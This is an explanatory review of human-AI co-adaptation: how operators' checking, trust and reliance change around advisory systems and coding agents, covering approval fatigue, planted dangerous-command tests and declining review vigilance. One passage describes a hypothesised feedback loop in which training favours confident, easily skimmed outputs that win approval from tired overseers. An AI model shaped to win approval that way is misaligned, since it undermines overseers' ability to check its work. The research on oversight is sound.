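# Human-AI co-adaptation at work: how people and deployed models change each other

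## What co-adaptation is and how the loop is built

In human-AI co-adaptation, people and an AI system change in response to each other over weeks or months of work. People change how often they check the system's output, learn where it tends to fail, and come to rely on it or ignore it. The system changes because its developers retrain or tune it on records of what those people did. Each side is therefore adapting to something that is also changing. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), robotics and machine learning have studied parts of this process, often under different names.

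A hypothetical example from a plant control room shows how the parts connect. A chemical company installs an advisory system beside the existing controls of a distillation column. The system reads temperatures, pressures and flows, and sometimes recommends a change, such as a cut in the steam that heats the base of the column. The operator (the person who works with the system) may check the trend displays to see whether the cut makes sense, or may skip the check because the last two hundred recommendations were fine. The operator then accepts the recommendation or overrides it by trimming the cut or refusing it. The software logs the advice, the response and what the column did next.

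Some months later, engineers retrain the model on that log and install a new version. It may recommend smaller cuts because operators kept halving the old ones. But the operators' habits still fit the old version. If they keep halving recommendations that retraining has in effect already halved, the column gets too little correction, and the log fills with edits that will mislead the next retraining.

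Nobody in this story rated anything, so the log holds implicit feedback, meaning signals from ordinary work such as accepting, editing or undoing. This feedback is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because an operator who studied the trends for two minutes and agreed leaves the same entry as one who pressed "accept" without looking.

### The fast loop and the slow loop

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) splits this cycle into two loops. In the fast interaction loop, the system observes, models the situation, estimates how uncertain it is, and intervenes. In the slow adaptation loop, the outcome is evaluated, and then both partners adapt. The loops share a store of knowledge that includes models of individual operators, records of how well the system's confidence has matched its accuracy, interaction histories and model versions. In the control room, the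 fast loop runs many times a shift, each time covering one piece of advice and the response to it. The slow loop includes retraining, the operator's growing habits and any gain or loss of skill.

Moghaddam and Alipour give the example of a factory aisle that people share with mobile robots. Within a single shift, the robots leave more room around a technician who cuts corners. Across shifts, they learn about pacing from overrides, since an operator who repeatedly waves a robot aside at the handover point is expressing a preference. Over months, the operators learn where the robots give way and begin to depend on it. Moghaddam and Alipour call all three adaptation, even the one that happens within a shift, so how long a change takes is only a rough guide to which loop it belongs to. A better test is whether the system's models or the operator's habits change, as they do in the slow loop. The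 fast loop uses them as they are.

The distinction matters because the fast loop can look healthy while the slow one deteriorates. Operators can accept advice for a month, with temperatures stable throughout, even though they have stopped checking it. Within the slow loop, model updates are also easier to control than operators' habits. Moghaddam and Alipour want engineers to run every update silently beside the live version, pass it through a validation gate, and keep the means to withdraw it. No one can track operators' habits by version number or roll them back overnight. The model is a design, though, and Moghaddam and Alipour use the aisle only to show that one setting can fill every stage, without claiming that the example generalizes.

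### Adaptation on one side or on both

Co-adaptation requires people to adjust to the model and the model to adjust to what people do. Much adaptation runs in only one direction. A writing assistant may learn a user's preferences from edits while the user carries on as before, or a clinician may learn where a diagnostic model fails although no one ever updates it. Cancelling the retraining in the control room would also make the adaptation one-sided, because the operators would still change but the system would not.

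In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2024), Kumar, Chen and Wang found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that the prefix "co" sometimes means "mutual" and sometimes only "collaborative". In one definition they report, co-adaptation is the stage in which partners change their behaviour to suit the task and each other, while co-learning is the longer process in which they also sustain, through communication, the behaviour that worked. A paper with "co-adaptation" in its title may still describe an agent that adjusts to a person who never changes. Kumar and colleagues included such papers for comparison, and they class about 6 per cent of the papers they reviewed as one-way adaptation.

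### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation of how well the system will perform. Reliance is whether the operator actually uses the output. Trust calibration is how closely trust matches the system's actual reliability. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) list trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation, and they add that use is hard to predict because people differ widely.

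So reliance is weak evidence of trust. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The plant's control log would show low reliance, which a reader might take for distrust. Bainbridge connects the episode with skill, since people who stay in practice know that they can take over if they must. The advisory system's log has the same limitation, because it records acceptances and overrides but not the reasons for them. Moghaddam and Alipour describe work that uses reliance as an observable stand-in for trust. That is practical, but a model that updates on reliance may treat a busy operator as a trusting one.

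Relying too much on automation produces two different errors, which Parasuraman and Riley describe as monitoring failures and decision biases. In automation complacency, the operator checks an automated system less, usually after it has worked well, and so misses its failures. In automation bias, the operator follows a suggestion instead of looking for evidence, even if other information contradicts it. For example, a complacent operator who has not looked at the pressure trend for an hour does not notice that a sensor has stuck. An operator under automation bias sees that the pressure reading does not fit the advice but follows the advice anyway. An extra alarm might help the complacent operator, but it would do much less for the other, who already had the information.

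Moghaddam and Alipour point out that a worker who no longer glances up at an approaching robot may be complacent or merely used to it, and that an observer can tell which only when the robot does something unusual. Measuring complacency therefore requires real or staged failures, and a reliable system has few real ones.

### Bainbridge's argument

Most worries about the human half of the loop are older than machine learning in the workplace. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

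Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the process, which both fade without use, and an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator who must step in during an emergency does not have that time. Something has probably also gone wrong with the process by then, so an operator whose skills have faded needs more skill than usual.

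Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person, Bainbridge writes, citing experiments on vigilance, cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if the company installed it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge asks on what basis anyone could do that if human judgement was inadequate in the first place.

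The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice. Bainbridge also argued that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking, and reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who works out the sequence of actions alone. This closely describes the advisory system in the control room. The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure the size of these effects.

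The automation Bainbridge describes does not learn from its operators. The closest example is a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse, in which a computer took over some decisions when other tasks were waiting. Under manual control it did this when one other task was waiting, and under autopilot when three were. The computer adjusted to the operator's workload, but by a rule the experimenters had fixed in advance.

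### Levels of automation

Other research tried to describe how much a machine does. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles with their manipulators and sensors, and became known for a ten-level scale that runs from full human control to full automation. At some levels in between, the computer suggests an action or carries it out once the person approves. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels.

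A single scale of automation can't show that a machine does much of one kind of work and little of another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The control-room adviser would rank high on analysis and low on execution. They started from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and proposed judging a design by its effects on workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill.

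Experiments gave this some support. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that people doing a dynamic control task benefited most when the machine carried out decisions, but only during normal operation. When the automation failed, operators who had been relieved of carrying out decisions recovered worse. Others doubt how far such results apply to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, human factors models were of little use in predicting performance, although they cite their own paper for this, which was still in preparation.

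The levels also fall short for co-adaptation because they describe the division of labour on paper, while the division in practice can drift. The adviser in the control room might keep the same nominal level for two years while its operators go from checking every recommendation to checking almost none, by which point the system is making the decisions.

### Models that change with their users

For the machine half of the loop, *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes interactive machine learning as training with rapid, focused and incremental updates, meaning that the model changes immediately in response to the user, in one particular respect, and by a small amount. The paper contrasts this with an older project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures for biochemists. The practitioners would produce a grouping, meet the biochemists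 to hear what was wrong with it, adjust the settings and return with another. Frustrated by how slow this was, the practitioners went on to develop algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

Faster updates changed the users as well. Amershi and colleagues describe students in a music and computer science course who used Wekinator, a system that learns to turn gestures into sounds from examples the user supplies. The students learned to recognise noise in their examples and to give cleaner ones. Some also changed their goals to match what the system seemed able to learn. A professional cellist training a gesture recogniser discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought.

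These are observations of a few people at a creative task, but they show both directions of change in detail. The shift in goals makes them hard to interpret, because when a student ends up satisfied, the instrument may have improved or the student may have settled for what it could do. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the user's influence on the resulting model from the system's. This is even harder in a plant, because an operator's override is pooled with everyone else's and may have no visible effect for months, whereas the Wekinator student hears the effect of each new example almost at once.

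### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

A human in the loop is a person who supplies feedback, checks output or authorises actions while a system runs. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) distinguishes this from a human "on" the loop, who monitors the system and may intervene but whom the system does not require. It also treats interactive machine learning as a type of human-in-the-loop AI. Another type is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers turn people's preferences into a reward signal used to train a model.

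The phrase covers so much because it has several origins. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace three in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the person provides data for further training. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps with some autonomy, now has all three roles.

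When a control-room operator presses "accept", that one action can serve as the safety check, the permission and the training example, but these uses have different requirements. Permission only requires that the operator is entitled to make the decision, while a useful training example requires the decision to reflect the quality of the advice. An operator who accepts a mediocre recommendation because a delay would be worse has given valid permission but a poor training example.

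Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that builds on this. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts explanations because they are fluent. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as approval is not a reliable sign that an action was correct and well examined. Theirs is a position paper, and they call the loop "potential". They cite evidence for several of the links on the human side but do not measure a model that changed in this way because its overseers were tired.

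### How thin the direct evidence is

That gap is typical. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 involved no adaptation. In 12 the people adapted to the AI, in 8 the AI adapted to the people, and in 7 the adaptation was mutual. Only 11 of the 50 covered more than one episode, although changes such as loss of skill take many episodes to appear. The seven works on mutual adaptation include robots and people learning joint routines, discussion groups whose positions shifted as an AI mediator revised its draft statements, and a theoretical account of how whole populations and AI systems might change together.

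These counts don't show how common each kind of research is, because Moghaddam and Alipour selected works to cover the range of mechanisms and stopped searching when new candidates added no new category to their scheme. The selection could distort the proportions either way, since it favoured work with an adaptive mechanism but also admitted sensing benchmarks and similar resources in which nobody had a chance to adapt. Kumar and colleagues report two-way adaptation in about 84 per cent of their papers, against 14 per cent here, mainly because they set out to collect two-way studies, so their figure doesn't show how common such research is either.

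In one of the studies that Kumar and colleagues list, 69 people did a table-carrying task with a robot. Several others, with 10 to 37 participants each, used a simulated restaurant with a robot waiter, and one marble-maze game had two participants. A study of air cargo logistics is unusual in looking at a working business. Tasks like table carrying can establish that mutual adaptation happens, but a session with a robot is very different from working with an advisory system for two years.

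A study of the whole loop would have to follow the same people through successive versions of a model. Moghaddam and Alipour ask for repeated episodes with the same partners, measures of reliance over time, not only at the end, and a comparison in each episode between the joint result and the best that either partner achieves alone. That comparison requires an unassisted baseline, a separate measure of how well people do the task without the system. Without one, steady results from the control room could mean that the model is improving while the operators are getting worse.

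## How attention falls when a system is usually right

The operator in the control room has alarms to answer, a log to keep and other equipment to run, and every minute spent checking the adviser against the trend displays takes time from that work. Most checks on a reliable adviser only confirm that the advice was fine, while a neglected alarm soon causes trouble. So the operator shifts a little attention from the adviser to the other tasks. The operator then finds fewer of the adviser's errors, because many show up only when somebody checks. This makes the adviser seem more reliable than it is, so the operator checks even less.

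All of this can happen with a model that never changes. Experiments usually fix the automation's behaviour in advance, so they show only how the system affects the operator's attention. The field data come from products that developers kept updating, but they too cover only what users did, not how that behaviour then changed the product.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that attention is central to both, though researchers had long treated them as separate problems. They found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it.

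In their model, how likely an operator is to neglect the automated task depends on how reliable and consistent the automation is, the operator's attitudes and traits, and the situation, especially the workload. An operator who neglects the task checks the raw data less often, or looks at it without taking it in, and loses track of what the system is doing. This does no harm while the automation works. When it fails, the same lapse of attention leads the operator either to miss the failure or to follow the wrong advice.

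The tendency to neglect then changes with experience, growing when the operator checks less and nothing bad happens, and weakening after a failure with noticeable consequences. A reliable system runs for many uneventful hours for each noticeable failure, so most of the operator's experience encourages less checking. An error without visible consequences presumably has the same effect as another uneventful hour.

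The evidence that personal traits matter is weaker than the evidence that workload does. Scores on a questionnaire about people's potential for complacency correlate at about 0.60 with a boredom-proneness scale and at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday mental lapses, according to a review by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation. These correlations are only between questionnaires, so they don't show that high scorers miss more failures at work.

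Parasuraman and Manzey drew their model as a diagram of influences, without equations, so it does not predict how fast checking will fall. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a neural-network simulation of the operator. The simulation reproduces the decline in monitoring, the effect of task complexity, and the recovery that experimenters see when they periodically return control to the operator. Since such a simple learner shows the same pattern, it may be possible to explain complacency without laziness or a careless character.

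### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

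For some participants the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied. When Parasuraman and colleagues had participants only monitor, without the manual tasks, they detected failures very efficiently whether reliability varied or not.

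The single-task result is more informative. If people had missed failures simply because they trusted the automation, they should also have missed them when they had nothing else to do. Competition for attention explains the difference better. The main comparison shows that it matters whether reliability stays constant. It doesn't show that reliable systems make people complacent, because it grouped constant low reliability with constant high reliability. In other experiments that tested the level of reliability, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the monitoring by hand.

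Participants in the 1993 study met repeated failures within a short time, unlike people working with a reliable product. Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would catch just one failure in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Participants who also had to manage fuel and do a tracking task were worse at catching the automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than if it came in the last ten. Participants who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

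Another group watched a very simple display for a rare signal, and they too got worse with time. This helps reconcile the 1993 result with Bainbridge's point that nobody can watch a quiet display for long. Attention seems to fail when a task is dull and also when other work takes over. People may avoid both problems for half an hour if they have only one task and it is absorbing enough. A night shift monitoring a stable distillation column can be dull for hours and then suddenly very busy.

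Most later experiments also found an association between high reliability and missed failures. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays, and tested over three sessions whether they would detect a single automation failure. Monitoring got worse as trust in the system rose. But all these experiments used flight simulations, and their participants had at most hours of experience with the automation. Repeating the effect in similar simulators makes it more credible in that setting, but does much less to answer Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about whether such results apply to real control rooms.

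### After the first visible failure

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, noticing a failure should make people check the system's work again. Some AI users describe this happening. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". It is harder to learn from interviews how long this renewed attention lasts.

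They then ran a laboratory study in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the supplied tests, and sometimes contained a silent defect, an error that the tests did not reveal. Participants were told plainly in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, but they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

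Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. If this holds up, the effect of a visible failure largely wears off after one correct task. But those 11 tasks came from six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. People who had not yet met the visible failure in that round resolved about 39%. Fading alertness should return people to about that rate, not lower it to 9%, so some of the gap is probably chance.

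Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their earlier solutions had turned out. Learning about errors they missed may improve people's checking more than encountering obvious errors does, though the participants had also had more practice by the second round.

### When less checking is reasonable

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Several of the 12 interviewees said they checked important work and let trivial work pass. One called the remaining lapses a problem of discipline rather than awareness, but another admitted that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." People are complacent when they check less than the error rate and the stakes justify.

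Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations to plant operators, 10 of them wrong. The operators check 90% of the recommendations and catch 80% of the errors in those they check. They catch 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 errors and miss 2.8. Engineers then halve the model's error rate, and the operators, who have noticed the improvement, check only 30%. They now catch 5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2 of the 5 errors and miss 3.8. About a third more errors reach the plant than before, even though the model makes half as many.

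In general, the number of errors that pass is

N × p × (1 − c × d),

where N is the number of items, p the error rate, c the share of items checked and d the chance that a check catches an error. With the better model, checking could have fallen as far as 55% before the plant was worse off than at the start.

The number of errors operators catch falls from 7.2 to 1.2, a factor of six, although the true error rate only halves. Operators who judge the adviser by the errors they catch will therefore overestimate its improvement and may check even less. They could avoid this by dividing the number of errors they catch by the number of items they check, but people rarely keep count of those items in their heads.

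The example assumes that operators choose what to check without regard to where the errors are. If an experienced operator checks only 30% of items but chooses ones that include 4 of the 5 errors, the operator catches 3.2 and only 1.8 pass, fewer than before. The example also assumes that a check stays equally effective when errors become rare. That is doubtful, because the remaining errors may be subtler and the operator less ready to see them. It treats all errors as equally harmful, assumes that nobody catches them later, and leaves out good advice that operators wrongly reject. The fall in checking from 90% to 30% is also an assumption.

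The operators may have been reasonable to check less, even when more errors get through. Each check on the old model prevented 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 errors, or one error per 125 checks. On the new model, it takes 250 checks to prevent one. If preventing an error is worth 200 checks, it made sense to check every recommendation from the old model, but it doesn't make sense to check the new model's recommendations at random. If preventing an error is worth 10,000 checks, as it might be on a distillation column, the operators should have kept checking nearly everything, and a fall to 30% is complacency.

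Real operators don't know the error rate and have to learn it by checking, so some checks are worth making just to keep the estimate current, especially after a model update. Also, the person who saves time by checking less is often not the one who bears the consequences of an error. A programmer who skims a review the night before a deadline is hardly irrational, but the company may have wanted a more careful review, even if it took longer.

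### Alerts and permission requests

False alarms reduce attention in the same way. When an alarm is nearly always false, the operator learns that investigating it almost never changes what to do, just as with checking a recommendation that is nearly always right. Suppose that 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a dangerous state, and that an alarm detects 95% of those but also sounds on 2% of safe readings. About 21 alarms will sound for every 1,000 readings, and only one will be real. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much neglect of automation on false alarms, and noted that designers often balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the condition is.

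AI agents have introduced a new kind of alert, the permission request. The agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and the right answer is nearly always yes. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the coding tool Cursor, state in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that after enough repeated prompts "people stop reading carefully". This effect is commonly called "approval fatigue". In a small user study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 3 of 16 participants read such prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

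The wording of approval prompts makes this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that gave the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval does harm. But they do show why a careful user might stop reading prompts that lack the information needed to decide.

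Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The same people can evidently reject a request when it is rare and gives them something to judge, though plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

Most commands are probably harmless, so approval rates alone don't show whether people read them before approving. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

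That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, or they may have cared little because they were in a test environment and not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low number.

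Like the control-room log, a record of approved prompts doesn't show who looked before agreeing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. This is a problem for tools that use past approvals to decide which actions no longer need approval.

### Lost vigilance or a new way of supervising

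Longer records from working programmers also show approval rising, but they are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over about seven months and 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

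Yu and colleagues consider whether reviewers approved more because they had learned that the agents deserved more trust, because their workload was growing, or because they had stopped looking closely out of habit. They favour habit, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But careful reviewers would show the same pattern if the code had improved, since they would find fewer faults to comment on. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which suggests that better code was not the whole explanation. However, each reviewer gained experience as time passed, so a statistical model can only partly separate the two effects.

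Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people interrupt an agent while it is working, which approval rates don't measure. Claude Code's default setting at the time required users to approve each action, but they could switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

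Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the experienced user resembles the operator in the worked example who checks less but checks the right things. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

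The same figures are also consistent with a loss of vigilance. A user who has stopped reading prompts will turn on auto-approval to avoid them. With no prompts to refuse, the user will then have to interrupt the agent whenever it does something conspicuously wrong, so interruptions would rise even if the user noticed fewer problems. Not every interruption means that the user noticed a mistake, either. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In others, they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone.

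Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may only reflect people leaving a default they never wanted. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, so they may have differed from the rest from the start.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in, but the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives this little support. Detection of silent defects rose with Python skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but not with experience of AI agents. With 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit from that experience. If people really refuse only about one dangerous command in seven when prompted, the prompts provide little protection, so the strategy account may still be right that little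 is lost by switching them off.

To tell whether users are becoming less vigilant or only changing how they supervise, researchers would need to measure what share of the agent's mistakes users stop, and how that share changes in the same people as they gain experience. Counting interruptions is not enough, because the count leaves out mistakes nobody noticed. If users are becoming less vigilant, the share should fall, especially for mistakes that produce no error message. If they have only changed how they supervise, the share should hold steady for the mistakes that matter, and interruptions should cluster around risky actions and come before any damage.

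Measuring whether attention has fallen requires an independent record of mistakes, drawn from later bug reports and reversed changes or from errors that researchers plant. It also requires comparisons within one version of the model on tasks of similar difficulty. Activity logs would be a poor substitute, because careful supervision may look much like inactivity in a log of keystrokes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who resolved a silent defect had spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one.

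## How trust follows a system's reliability, and when it does not

Whether operators can safely check less depends on how reliable the adviser is, which they usually have to judge from their own experience. If their trust followed reliability closely, they would grow warier soon after an update made the adviser worse, and reduced checking would be much less dangerous. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have studied how closely trust follows reliability, first in simulated industrial plants and more recently with physicians. Most of these studies, like the experiments on attention, cover only how a system changes people.

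### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can fit a system well in one respect and badly in another. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and in machines, uses three terms to describe this fit. One is calibration, which is how closely a person's level of trust matches what the system can do. Trust that is too high is called overtrust, and trust that is too low is called distrust.

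Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an adviser's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% while an operator's trust rises only from 70 to 75 on a 100-point scale, the resolution is poor. Trust would still look perfectly calibrated if measured when accuracy was about 72%.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular time. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the control-room adviser on steam flow but doubt it on pressure. One with high temporal specificity might trust it less during a start-up, because the model was trained mainly on steady operation, and more once the column settled. Without specificity, an operator trusts every recommendation equally, including the bad ones, even if that trust is well calibrated on average.

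### Trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Operators could use each controller or do its task by hand. Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with the plant. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and had to cope with both transient and continuous faults.

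In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. According to Lee and See's summary, trust fell after a transient fault and then gradually recovered. With a continuous fault, it declined until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. So trust seems to have depended partly on how faulty the controller was and partly on whether operators could get good results with it.

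Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which relates each trust rating to earlier ratings and events. A fault affects trust most strongly at first, and the effect then decays exponentially. The model's time constant measures how quickly trust adjusts to a change in the controller. Lee and See treat this constant as a measure of temporal specificity.

The loss of trust was also fairly specific to its cause. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) found the same in another simulated process, but distrust of one function did spread to another function of the same component. A modern adviser may use a single model to make hundreds of kinds of recommendation. If operators treat that model as one component, a conspicuous error about pressure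 could also lower their trust in its advice on steam flow, whether or not the error has any bearing on that advice.

Operators' use of an automatic controller depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust in the controller. They leaned towards manual control when they distrusted the controller and were confident in themselves, and towards automatic control when they doubted their own ability. In Lee's second experiment, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but it does not show how much trust explains alone. The model also described operators' choices in a third experiment with different faults.

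People may override an automated system because they have little trust in it or because they have high confidence in themselves. Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

In the fourth pasteurisation experiment, operators looked more often at the controllers they did not trust. This connects trust to the decline in checking, because operators who trust an adviser too much will also check it too rarely to discover that it is less reliable than they think.

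### A simple rule for updating trust

A rule with the same exponential form is easy to work through by hand:

new trust = old trust + a × (observed reliability − old trust)

Trust runs from 0 to 1, and the parameter *a* sets how far it moves after each outcome. If outcomes arrive one at a time, observed reliability is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. With *a* = 0.05, a failure lowers trust from 0.95 to about 0.90, and the next success raises it by only about 0.005.

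Suppose engineers install a new version of the adviser and its reliability drops from 0.95 to 0.60. Operators start with trust of 0.95. Their luck will differ, but their average trust after n outcomes is

0.60 + 0.35 × 0.95ⁿ.

Average trust is still about 0.73 after 20 outcomes, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36, and it is about 0.63 after 50. Only outcomes the operator sees count. An operator who checks three recommendations in ten will need about 67 recommendations to see 20 outcomes, and about 27 of those 67 will be wrong.

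A larger a would shorten the delay. With a = 0.2, average trust would fall to about 0.60 within 20 outcomes. But a single failure would lower trust from 0.95 to 0.76, even if the adviser were as reliable as before. Trust would also keep fluctuating after its average had reached the right level. At a constant reliability of 0.60, its standard deviation would be about 0.16, compared with 0.08 at the slower rate.

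Adjusting trust slowly makes sense while a system stays the same, but it causes problems just after the system changes. An operator who knows that engineers have installed a new version has good reason to give recent outcomes more weight for a while. If nobody announces the update, the operator will interpret the first few errors as bad luck.

### Why real operators depart from the rule

Operators give failures more weight than successes. Lee and See conclude that trust in an automated system tends to depend most on its worst behaviour. In Muir and Moray's experiments, any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

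The rule can allow for this with separate rates for successes and failures. If r is the true reliability and failures count k times as much as successes, average trust settles at

r / (r + k × (1 − r)).

With an illustrative value of k = 3, trust settles at 0.86 in a system that is right 95% of the time and at 0.33 in one that is right 60% of the time. The operator trusts both systems less than their reliability warrants, and the gap is much larger for the worse one. Trust also depends on how predictable a fault is. According to Lee and See, a small fault with erratic effects harmed trust more than a large but constant one. Operators can learn to compensate for a constant fault, such as a controller that always delivers 10% too little.

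Muir and Moray also reported that trust begins as faith in a machine and comes to depend on its dependability and then its predictability. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. That result concerns how trust develops, and it leaves open whether minor faults reduce trust as much as Muir and Moray found.

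Unseen errors raise trust, because an operator who never learns that a recommendation was wrong will probably count it as a success. If the operator notices only half the errors of a system that is right 60% of the time, the system will appear to be right 80% of the time. An operator who also counts failures three times as heavily as successes will settle at a trust level of 0.57, close to the system's true reliability of 0.60. Trust then looks well calibrated only because the two mistakes nearly cancel out.

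Operators who switch a controller off also stop gathering evidence about it, because they no longer see what it would have done. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover when reliability improved. It could also magnify small initial differences in trust. A slightly more trusting operator uses the controller, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while a slightly warier one stays with manual control and learns nothing new about it. The adviser in the control room is easier to monitor because its recommendations remain visible after the operator rejects them, but the operator usually doesn't learn what accepting them would have led to.

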